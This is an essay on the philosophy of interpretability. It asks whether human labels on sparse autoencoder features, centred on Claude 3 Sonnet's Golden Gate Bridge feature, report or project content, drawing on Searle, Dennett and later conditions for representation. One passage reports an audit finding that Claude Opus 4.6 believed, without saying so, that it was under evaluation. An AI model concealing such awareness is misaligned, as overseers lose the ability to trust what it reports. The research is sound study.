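# Do human labels for a language model's learned features report content or project it?

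## How a learned feature is found and given a name

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a pattern in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. The company's researchers described the pattern that May. It becomes strong when the model processes text about the bridge. When the researchers forced it to ten times its highest recorded strength, the model started to describe itself as the bridge. The researchers catalogued the feature as 34M/31164353 and later based its name on the texts that activated it.

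This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that explains the behaviour of neural networks by analysing their internal workings. Researchers have found and named features for Margaret Thatcher, immunology, bugs in computer code, flattery and secrecy, and they draw conclusions from the names. If a feature labelled "secrecy" is active while a model drafts an answer, that looks like evidence about the model. How good the evidence is depends on what the label does. It might report a subject that the internal state already had. It might give the state that subject, as the key on a map makes a blue line stand for a river. Or the researchers may have read a concept of their own into numbers that are not about that concept.

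### From activations to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. One can treat a list of D numbers as a point in a space of D dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers, and each list can contain more or less of that direction.

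A network's individual neurons are the obvious units to study, but early results with them were poor. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined a very small one-layer language model and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation at the time was superposition. On this hypothesis, each subject has its own direction in the space of neuron activations. A space of many dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can represent far more subjects than it has neurons, and each neuron helps represent many of them.

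If that is right, the task is to recover the directions from the activations. The standard tool became the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units in a very large set. The full set of units is the autoencoder's dictionary, and one unit together with its direction is a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the bridge feature is one of the resulting units.

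The autoencoder works in two stages. An encoder first computes how active each feature is:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here **x** is the list of D activations at one token, rescaled to a standard size. Feature *i* has an activity, *a*, its own list of D learned weights, **w**, and its own offset, *c*. The encoder multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the offset. It then replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. For example, if the offset is −2, a weighted sum of 7 gives an activity of 5, while a weighted sum of 1 gives −1, which becomes 0, so the feature is off.

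A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features alone:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{k} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here **r** is the rebuilt list of activations, **k** is a learned constant, F is the number of features in the dictionary, and each **d** is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's activity and adds the results to **k**. For a sentence about sunset over the bridge, the sum might contain a large amount of the bridge feature's direction and smaller amounts of the directions for San Francisco, evenings and travel writing.

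Training adjusts the weights of both stages to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a great many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\left[\,|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + a_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)\right]$$

The squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones measures the error. The sum after it penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the penalty's weight (Templeton and colleagues used 5). The penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the length of its direction because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making all the activities tiny and all the directions long.

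The training loss rewards features that help reconstruct activations with few features active at once. It does not refer to bridges, words or the model's later output. This gives some reason to trust labels, because if a feature matches a subject that people recognise, nobody built that match into the training. But it also leaves no right answer to check the dictionary against. Templeton and colleagues concede that their loss is only a proxy for what they want, features that people can interpret, and that it is unclear what the ground truth would be.

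*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. The "34M" in the bridge feature's number refers to the largest. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the largest dictionary is less than one in a hundred thousand. The activations rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so the features missed up to 35% of it. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. That left the largest with roughly 12 million live features.

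Whether a subject gets its own feature depends on the size of the dictionary and how often the subject appears in text. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features before it had one dedicated to a subject that appears once in a billion tokens. The model can still carry information about a subject that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for New York State would together identify New York City. The absence of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information about a subject.

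The autoencoder might also pick up regularities in the training text that the model merely passes along. Bricken and colleagues tested this on their one-layer model by randomly shuffling its weights and training a new dictionary on the shuffled version. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to scattered bits of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the team could make little sense of them. The richer features came only from the intact model, so they reflect something the model learned. However, the test used a toy model, and it doesn't show whether what the model learned is about the subject named in the label.

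### From a feature to a label

After training, a feature has only an index number and a direction. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Careful researchers also sample passages that activate it only weakly. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single subject until someone inspects their weaker activations.

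A person then proposes a description and looks for cases that contradict it. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that became active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. The feature also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to typing errors in ordinary English, so it was not a general feature for misspellings. "Misspellings in code" failed too, because the feature also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. They settled on "code error" after ruling out the alternatives they had thought of, and added that they had not shown the feature to cover every kind of error.

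No team can do this by hand for millions of features, so language models now write most labels. Bricken and colleagues used a procedure adapted from earlier work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. Claude receives passages marked with the feature's activity on each token and writes an explanation. Claude then receives only the explanation and new passages, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and real activity, over 540 predictions per feature. Claude cannot see the real activity on the new passages when it makes these predictions, so any success must come from the explanation.

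Features scored higher than neurons on this test, and also when a human judged them. One of the researchers scored samples on a 14-point rubric without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. In another test, Claude used the explanations to predict which next tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely, although the explanations had not been written from that information. It chose correctly 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Later, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, provided an open-source version of the whole pipeline and five new ways of scoring explanations.

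A high score means the label accurately predicts when the feature is active. A different description that matched the same passages would score just as well, which is one reason people doubt labels.

### What activates the bridge feature

Specificity and sensitivity measure how well a label fits a feature. Specificity is the extent to which the feature is active only when the labelled subject is present, and sensitivity is how reliably it is active when the subject is present. Both are easy to compute for a subject that a simple program can recognise. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which a program can identify from character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. Sensitivity was less consistent,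 since the feature missed the common prefix "al-", on which a different feature was active instead.

No simple program can tell whether a passage refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, rate how well the text matched the label for roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. It rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the label. The printed examples mention a huge park next to the bridge and a drive to reach it before sunset. Another example is about a different structure, which people often compare to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature evidently responds to a mention of the bridge, even when the passage is about something else.

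The feature also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing among them. The strength of the activation might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant. The feature might respond strongly to central cases and weakly to related ones. The autoencoder might have separated its features imperfectly, or directions that are not quite at right angles might interfere with one another. Or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only when activations are weak. They worry little about the weak activations because they think strong ones have the most effect on what a model does. Bricken and colleagues could support that claim well in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation, but they acknowledged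 that the argument is not conclusive for larger models.

There is less evidence on sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure systematically, so they offered a basic check instead. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of all the features in the dictionary in every case. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. So the label cannot refer only to the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". But the check does not give a rate, and nobody has published a count of the passages about the bridge on which the feature does not activate.

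The features closest in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fit its label. They include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away. Anthropic's summary for general readers also lists nearby features for Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, set in San Francisco, and the 1906 earthquake.

The bridge feature is named for the Golden Gate Bridge because it is active on the bridge and its activity drops sharply on everything else. A feature in the smallest dictionary also responds to the bridge, but it responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel too, and its label is "Monuments and popular tourist attractions". The bridge feature is a favourable case, because Templeton and colleagues picked it, along with three others, for its straightforward interpretation. They warn that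 the four are not representative of the dictionaries. If the reasoning from activity to content fails for this feature, it is unlikely to work for "inner conflict" or "secrecy".

### The tools in use by 2026

Sparse autoencoders are now one of several methods for finding features, but researchers have kept developing them since the papers of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June presented a new "turn-averaged" variety, and Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for browsing features and their labels, announced more autoencoders in May and June. An older alternative is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept chosen in advance. The label therefore comes before the direction, the reverse of the order with an autoencoder.

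Some newer methods label something other than autoencoder features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, objected that a typical autoencoder feature combines so many neurons that tracing how one feature leads to another becomes unmanageable. Their transcoders imitate the computation a layer performs instead of rebuilding the activations at one point. Other researchers have gone back to individual neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the famous examples of polysemantic neurons were misread, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though the neurons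 usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other methods translate activations into words without using a dictionary. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined that October in *Circuits Updates*, reads out the concepts active at a model's intermediate layers. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so a description is scored by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it. The training does not directly reward faithful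 descriptions. The team still used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and reported cases in which "Claude believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation. They corroborated their findings with independent methods, but they described Claude as having a belief with a definite content.

The goals of interpretability research have changed along with its tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models completely to monitoring them and investigating misbehaviour. If anything, this makes labels matter more, because an investigator who wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted needs accurate labels.

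### Vehicle and content

All these methods pair an internal item with words, and philosophers have standard terms for keeping the two sides apart. A representation's vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and its content is what that state represents, or is about. On a paper map, the vehicle is a line of ink and the content is a road. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, a term that is not specifically about intending.

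Interpretability researchers have used the word "feature" for both parts of a network and things in the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the philosophy of interpretability, collects examples from two of the field's founding papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which makes a feature part of the network, but they also referred to "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things in the world, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes used it for directions in a network's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the Golden Gate Bridge itself as an example of a feature in the worldly sense. Templeton and colleagues, who introduced the bridge feature, also use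 the word in both ways. They call the units of the autoencoder "features", and in explaining their assumptions they write of "meaningful concepts – referred to as features".

"Feature" can mean either a unit in an autoencoder's dictionary or a concept, so the word can imply that a model has a concept before anyone has argued for it. "Claude has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean only that one unit has a certain number and label, or it may credit the model with a concept of the bridge. From here on, "feature" means only the internal item. The autoencoder supplies a candidate vehicle, an item that may carry content, and the label is a hypothesis about that content. Williams and colleagues point out that the hypothesis needs a theory of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

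### The argument from activation and steering

Researchers defend the hypothesis with two kinds of evidence. Templeton and colleagues set out to show that when a feature is active the labelled subject is reliably present, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. The intervention is steering: they set a feature's activity to a chosen value while the model runs and watch how the output changes. Anthropic's summary draws the moral that features are probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

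1. The feature is strongly active only when the bridge is in the context.
2. Amplifying the feature produces talk of the bridge.
3. A state that tracks a thing and drives behaviour towards it represents that thing.
4. So the feature represents the bridge.
5. So the label reports content that the feature had before anyone named it.

The experiments bear on both opening premises, which are stronger together than alone. Templeton and colleagues based the label only on the feature's activity. They then steered the feature in conversations where it had been inactive, and the output changed as one would expect from the label. If interpreters had simply imposed the label on a meaningless direction, it would not be expected to predict that change. Whatever else the label does, it captures a regularity that links the model's input to its output.

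Still, "the bridge is in the context" is shorthand. The context contains text that mentions the bridge, or a picture of it, and amplifying the feature produces more text. The conclusion in step 4 therefore holds only if the state tracks the bridge itself rather than text about it.

No experiment on Claude tests the premise in step 3, which is a theory of representation. Philosophers have disputed such theories for decades. In some, a state's content depends on what the state carries information about, in others on the state's function, and in others on how relations among the system's states correspond to relations among things in the world.

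Step 5 adds a claim about order. The feature's pattern of activity came before its name, because the researchers used the pattern to choose the name. But this doesn't show that the feature was about the bridge before they named it. Likewise, the stars of Orion were in place long before anyone saw a hunter in them. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked the related question of whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They said they were agnostic, but thought one result favoured the first view. They had trained a second one-layer model on the same text from a different random start, with its own dictionary. That dictionary contained a feature for Arabic script whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic script feature from the first model.

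## Original content, derived content and what naming can add

Step 5 of the argument from activation and steering is that the bridge feature was about the bridge before anyone named it. Philosophers would call this original content, which a state has without anyone interpreting it. Derived content, by contrast, is content a thing has because people treat it as meaningful. Written words are the usual example. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain that the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because they belong to a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality*, Haugeland, Searle and Fodor all held some version of the view that words get their content from the minds of the people who use them.

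A line on a map of California likewise stands for the coast because a cartographer drew it for that purpose and readers take it that way. The philosopher John Searle held that such content is real even though it is derived. A blog essay, *Searle on As-If Intentionality & Linguistic Meaning* (2014), quotes his remark that there is "nothing metaphorical or as-if" about calling a map a correct representation of California. But he thought it was a metaphor to say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle explained that such metaphors come easily because our tools extend our purposes, so we describe them as if they had purposes too.

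Searle argued that computer programs have no original content. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching one set of symbols to another. He follows the rules and returns perfect answers to questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Critics replied that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. If he was right, step 4 of the argument is false for every feature in every model, whatever measurements of activity or steering show. But his argument depends on a judgement about what the person in the room understands, and a state might carry a simpler kind of content in a system that understands nothing.

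A thermometer is harder to classify than a map. The philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that the height of the mercury carries information about the temperature because a law of nature connects the two, whether or not anyone looks. But a manufacturer printed the numbers beside the tube, and the same height reads 20 on one scale and 68 on another. If the bridge feature's activity is like the mercury and its label is like the printed scale, then the activity carries information that doesn't depend on the label. This leaves open whether the feature has content, because having content takes more than carrying information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if a law also tied temperature to atmospheric pressure, the mercury would carry information about pressure too, and theories based on information have trouble explaining how a state could be wrong.

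### Renaming the feature

We can test what the label contributes by changing it. If the researchers had called the feature "Tuesday", or had used only its catalogue number, its activity would be the same, because the encoder's calculation doesn't use the name. They could also renumber every feature without changing the rebuilt activations or the loss, because the decoder's sum is the same in any order. If they deleted the whole dictionary, Claude 3 Sonnet would still answer questions as before. Steering the model by amplifying the feature would still make it describe itself as the bridge, whatever the feature was called.

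A feature stays the same whatever people call it, so if it has content that helps explain what the model does, the name did not supply that content. This doesn't show that the feature has such content, because a crack in a plaster wall also stays the same whatever people call it, and a crack isn't about anything.

The test also doesn't show that labels confer no content. Derived content depends on the people who use a thing, so it can change while the thing itself does not. If a publisher changes a map's key so that blue lines stand for railways, the map represents the land differently even though the ink is the same. Someone who thinks the label gave the feature its content would therefore also expect renaming to leave the computation unchanged.

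How researchers treat their labels is better evidence against that view. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a shopper with a shopping list and a detective who follows the shopper and writes down each purchase. The two lists might be identical, but if the shopper's list doesn't match the bag, the shopper has made a mistake in shopping, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the detective must correct the list. Templeton and colleagues worked like the detective. They gave up the label "misspellings in code" when they found that the feature also responded to division by zero. A publisher who decides that blue stands for railways cannot later discover that it stood for something else.

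So labels in research are reports, and they can be false. But the researchers corrected this label by checking it against the passages that activated the feature, which makes it a report of when the feature is active. Someone who denied that the feature was about anything could accept the same corrections.

### Wishful names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were giving their programs and data structures "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains that such names describe what programmers would like a program to do rather than what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's argument that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".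 McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. After models beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that a machine had outperformed people at understanding language, although the test covered only a limited version of that ability. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt use "suggestive definitions" for technical terms that bring in everyday connotations without an argument for them. Their examples include "thought vectors" and "the consciousness prior", and Lipton admits that he named a technique "fear". They say such a name is hard to undo because later papers must keep it or replace it, and either choice confuses readers.

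Only part of this complaint applies to learned features. McDermott's programmers named a loop when they wrote it, and the name described what they hoped it would do. Nobody wrote the bridge feature, and its original identifier, 34M/31164353, was as uninformative as G0034. Researchers looked at what activated the feature before they named it, and the label then led them to a correct prediction about steering. To that extent, they did what McDermott asked.

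His complaint is stronger when a label suggests more than the evidence supports. The label "secrecy" makes it easy to conclude that a model is keeping a secret, even if researchers chose it because the feature responds to passages about spies and passwords. Adapting McDermott's remedy, an investigator could replace the label with the feature's number and a list of the passages that activate it, and check how much of the conclusion still seems justified.

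In McDermott's programs, though, a programmer who wrote a data structure called GOAL normally meant it to hold a description of something for the program to achieve. The structure therefore had derived content, much as a written list does, even if it was silly to say that the program wanted anything. No programmer had such a purpose for the bridge feature. A blank name removes misleading connotations from both, but only GOAL has an author who can settle what it stands for.

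### Dennett's coin machine

Daniel Dennett rejected the search for original content because he thought that nothing has it, including human minds. In his essay with Haugeland, he gives the example of a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a physical state he calls Q, which one might translate as "this is a US quarter". Certain metal slugs also put the machine into Q, and sometimes it rejects a genuine quarter. Physics explains its responses to slugs and quarters equally well. Only the purposes of the people who design, own and use the machine make it a quarter detector that is sometimes wrong, rather than a detector of quarters-or-slugs that is right about both.

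Then someone moves the machine to Panama. American mints used the same stock for US quarters and for the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, and vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but now it is right when it accepts a quarter-balboa and wrong when it accepts a US quarter. For Dennett, when this change happens depends on how the machine came to be in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects the first one a customer inserts. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, and it becomes a quarter-balboa detector only after someone sees that it is useful and puts it to work.

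Most philosophers could accept this account of a drinks machine, but Dennett applies it to people as well. Imagine that Jones, who knows horses, arrives on a planet where the animals that look like horses are really another species, schmorses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe he is looking at a horse, or rightly believe he is looking at a schmorse? Believers in original content think this question has a correct answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett thinks the only relevant facts are the kind that settle what the drinks machine detects. In his view, a remembered shopping list has the same standing as one on paper. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes Dennett as tracing human content to "the intentionality of natural selection", which designed us as engineers designed the machine.

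The standard answer is that content cannot be borrowed from something that never had any. A map of California gets its content from the cartographer's thoughts about California. In natural selection, some organisms survive and others don't, but no agent chooses among them, so there are no thoughts from which content could be borrowed. If content first appeared in creatures that evolved this way, it has a history but is still "original" in the only sense required, which is that it was not borrowed.

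Nanay adds that selection does not fix a thing's function as a designer does. An engineer's decision is enough to give a corkscrew the function of opening bottles. But if a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for doing so, it must belong to the same type as those earlier hearts, and Nanay argues that no way of sorting organs into types can establish this. Sorting by shape fails because the hearts of fish and mammals differ, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Sorting by common descent fails because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg are related by descent but are not the same type of organ. Sorting by function would give the right groups, but selection was supposed to explain function. Nanay concludes that a computer's content is derived in a sense in which ours is not. This argument depends on disputed questions in the philosophy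 of biology, whereas the standard answer needs only the premise that selection has no thoughts from which our content could be derived.

Both answers address Dennett's claim that human content is borrowed. He also claims that where the facts about a state's function allow two readings, no deeper fact decides between them. Neither answer refutes this second claim, which bears directly on features. The bridge feature's weak responses to other landmarks count as errors if its label is "Golden Gate Bridge", but are correct if the label is something like "the Golden Gate Bridge and things associated with it". Specificity and sensitivity are rates of agreement with a label, so anyone who calculates them has already assumed a standard of correctness. The coin machine gets its standard from its owners. A feature might get one from the people who use it, the engineers who built the model or the writers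 of the model's training text.

### Features that people put to use

A label can make a difference when people act on it. Suppose a company finds that raising one feature makes a model's prose more formal, and sells access to the model with a dial marked "formality" that sets the feature's activity. The company selected the feature for what it could do, as the franchise holder selected the coin machine. Customers rely on the feature, and if the prose stays casual when they turn the dial up, they can complain that the dial doesn't work.

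The feature then acquires derived content, as a fuel gauge does. The gauge's needle carries information about the fuel in the tank because of how the parts are connected. The marks for "empty" and "full", and the drivers who rely on them, make it possible for the gauge to be wrong. Likewise, the formality feature affected the model's prose before the company found it, but the dial and the customers supply a standard that the feature can fail to meet.

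Content of this kind does little to support step 5. It dates from when people began to use the feature, so it can't explain anything the model did earlier. It is also the content of an instruction. A high setting on the dial means roughly "write formally", as an item on the shopper's list means "buy this". If the company used the same feature to monitor documents, high activity would mean "this text is formal", as an item on the detective's list means "the shopper bought this". A feature might be good for steering and poor for monitoring. Shone and Dunlap's single neurons, for example, did better against trained methods at steering than at detecting harmful text.

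A label can affect what a later model computes. Suppose a team uses a feature labelled "flattery" to find flattering replies in a set of training examples, and deletes them before training a new model. If the label had been "gratitude", the team might have kept those examples, and the new model would have ended up with different weights. This is consistent with the relabelling test, because the label changes what people do and leaves the old model's computations the same. The team uses the old model's feature as a gauge, which doesn't by itself establish what any state of the new model is about.

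The team could go further and train the new model so that one chosen direction activates only on flattery. The label would then come first, and the engineers' intention would give the state its function, as it does when they build a gauge. The researchers who found the bridge feature, by contrast, searched a finished model for directions that were already there.

### Labellers, designers and writers

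Labellers can therefore give a feature derived content, but only by using it or getting others to use it, and the feature has that content only from then on. If the bridge feature was already about the bridge before May 2024, its labellers did not give it that content.

The model's designers are not an obvious source either. Dennett and Haugeland say that a chess computer's internal states represent board positions, but they count this content as derived because people built the computer as a tool for their own ends. In a program written by hand, the programmer can decide which state stands for which position. Nanay holds that content is derived from a programmer only if the programmer's work is enough to explain it. The designers of Claude 3 Sonnet chose a training method and a body of text, but they did not decide that any state would stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, so their work alone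 does not explain why this direction goes with this bridge. Nanay also remarks that when systems acquire abilities without built-in routines, it becomes more plausible that a computer's content need not be derived at all.

The autoencoder also had designers, and they did build it for a definite purpose, to measure the model's activations. A feature's activity, say 5, measures roughly how much of a certain direction the activations contain. The content of that reading is derived, but it is about the model. Similarly, a thermometer in a patient's mouth measures the patient's temperature, but a doctor needs further evidence to identify the infection that raised it.

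That leaves the people who wrote the training text, who meant the bridge when they wrote "Golden Gate Bridge". Unlike the labellers, they influenced the model's computations, because training adjusted the weights to fit their words. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a similar case on a small scale, in which someone loads an encyclopedia into a computer and turns it into a question-answering system. Any meaning in its answers comes from people building and using the system for their own purposes, though naive users might think they were talking to a person.

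Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the words a language model produces can be meaningful in a stronger sense. Sceptics compare language models to an ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, which has not used the sentence. Grindrod replies that linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists, and that a model can use the words of that language meaningfully even if it has no beliefs or other mental states. Grindrod does not regard this meaning as derived, so it is disputed whether what a model takes from the writers of its training text counts as borrowed. But the argument is about words, which belong to a public language with a history of use. The bridge feature is a direction in a model's activations, and nobody had used it to refer to anything before 2024. If it inherited its reference from the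 training text, it must have done so in a different way from the words in the model's answers.

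## When an internal state represents anything

Step 3 of the argument from activation and steering is the premise that a state represents a thing if it tracks that thing and drives behaviour towards it. A doorbell looks like a counterexample. Current flows through the wire only when a visitor presses the button, and it rings a bell that brings someone to the door. The current therefore tracks visitors and drives behaviour towards them. But an electrician can explain the device with a switch, a wire and a bell, and calling the current a representation of a visitor adds nothing to that explanation.

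The philosopher William Ramsey has made a similar complaint about cognitive science. Ramsey (2015) argued in *Must Cognition Be Representational?* that defining cognition in terms of representation encourages notions of representation so thin that they explain nothing. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of an earlier book by Ramsey, Tonneau (2011) reports that Ramsey concluded that much of what researchers call representation is something simpler, such as a receptor that responds to a stimulus or a link in a causal chain.

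Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" even more loosely, often for any activation between a network's input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's view that treating every causally relevant state as a representation is "an utterly vacuous outlook". The bridge feature is a representation in this loose sense, but so is every activation in a network with random weights. Several philosophers have therefore proposed stricter conditions for representation in neural networks.

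### Harding's and Freiesleben's conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turned them into tests. She divides a model at one layer. The earlier part turns each input into a list of activations, and the later part turns that list into an output. She then fixes a task, which is a set of inputs with a way of scoring the outputs, and a property of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The pattern of activations over all the inputs represents the property if it meets three criteria:

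- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. They apply to a whole pattern because a single list of activations is uninformative by itself, like one message in an unknown code. Likewise, an activity of 5 in the bridge feature is informative only because the feature takes other values on other texts.

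To test for information, Harding trains a probe to predict the property from the activations and checks it on inputs it has not seen. Testing for use is harder. The experimenter has to remove the information about the property, leave everything else in the activations unchanged, and see whether the model does worse at the task. But nobody knows how the later layers read the information, or therefore exactly what to remove. Harding treats simple, successful probes as stand-ins for the later layers and looks for a change that makes all their predictions less certain. Because the same activations also carry information about other properties, she also requires that probes for those properties give roughly the same predictions as before. To find out whether Claude uses information about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, an experimenter would have to remove it without also removing information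 about San Francisco.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, has two conditions for when part of a model represents a learned concept:

- Coactivation: the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's functional role in the model's predictions.

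In Freiesleben's example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it used to get right. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence on individual units, mostly in image networks, and concluded that they often respond only weakly to the concepts they supposedly represent and do not play the same role.

The bridge feature, which is a direction rather than a single neuron, meets the conditions better than those units do, but less well than it might seem. Freiesleben's wording makes coactivation a matter of sensitivity, whereas most of the evidence on the bridge feature concerns specificity. Steering arguably satisfies the second condition as written, since it changed the bridge's role in Claude's answers, but it differs from the addition example, in which the network loses an ability.

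Freiesleben also uses "representation" in the scientific sense, in which the letter *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass. It represents mass because physicists chose it and use it for that purpose. A feature could therefore meet both conditions and still have only derived content.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman has the most general proposal. An internal state R of a system S represents a subject *z* if it meets four conditions:

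- Information: R carries information about *z*.
- Exploitability: S is able to exploit that information.
- Behaviour: by exploiting it, S can behave robustly in ways that relate to *z*.
- Role: R plays a mechanistic role in this behaviour, meaning that it is one of the causes at work in the mechanism that produces it.

Yetman claims that the four conditions are together sufficient for representation, but takes no position on whether they are necessary. A feature that fails one of them might therefore still represent something.

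"Information" here means mutual information, which Harding also uses. It measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Suppose half the passages in a collection are about the bridge. Let X be whether a passage is about the bridge and Y whether a certain feature is active on it. Without the feature, guessing X is like guessing a fair coin toss, so H(X) is 1 bit. If the feature is active on 90% of the bridge passages and 10% of the others, H(X|Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits of information about the subject. This amount can range from 0 bits, for a feature unrelated to the subject, to 1 bit, for one that predicts it perfectly.

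This condition is easy to meet. Yetman requires only that the mutual information be greater than zero, but expects it to be much higher in most real cases. A feature active on everything except the Golden Gate Bridge would carry as much information about the bridge as a feature active only on the bridge. A feature can also carry information about many subjects at once. One that is active mainly on the bridge also carries information about San Francisco, suspension bridges, tourism and the word "Golden".

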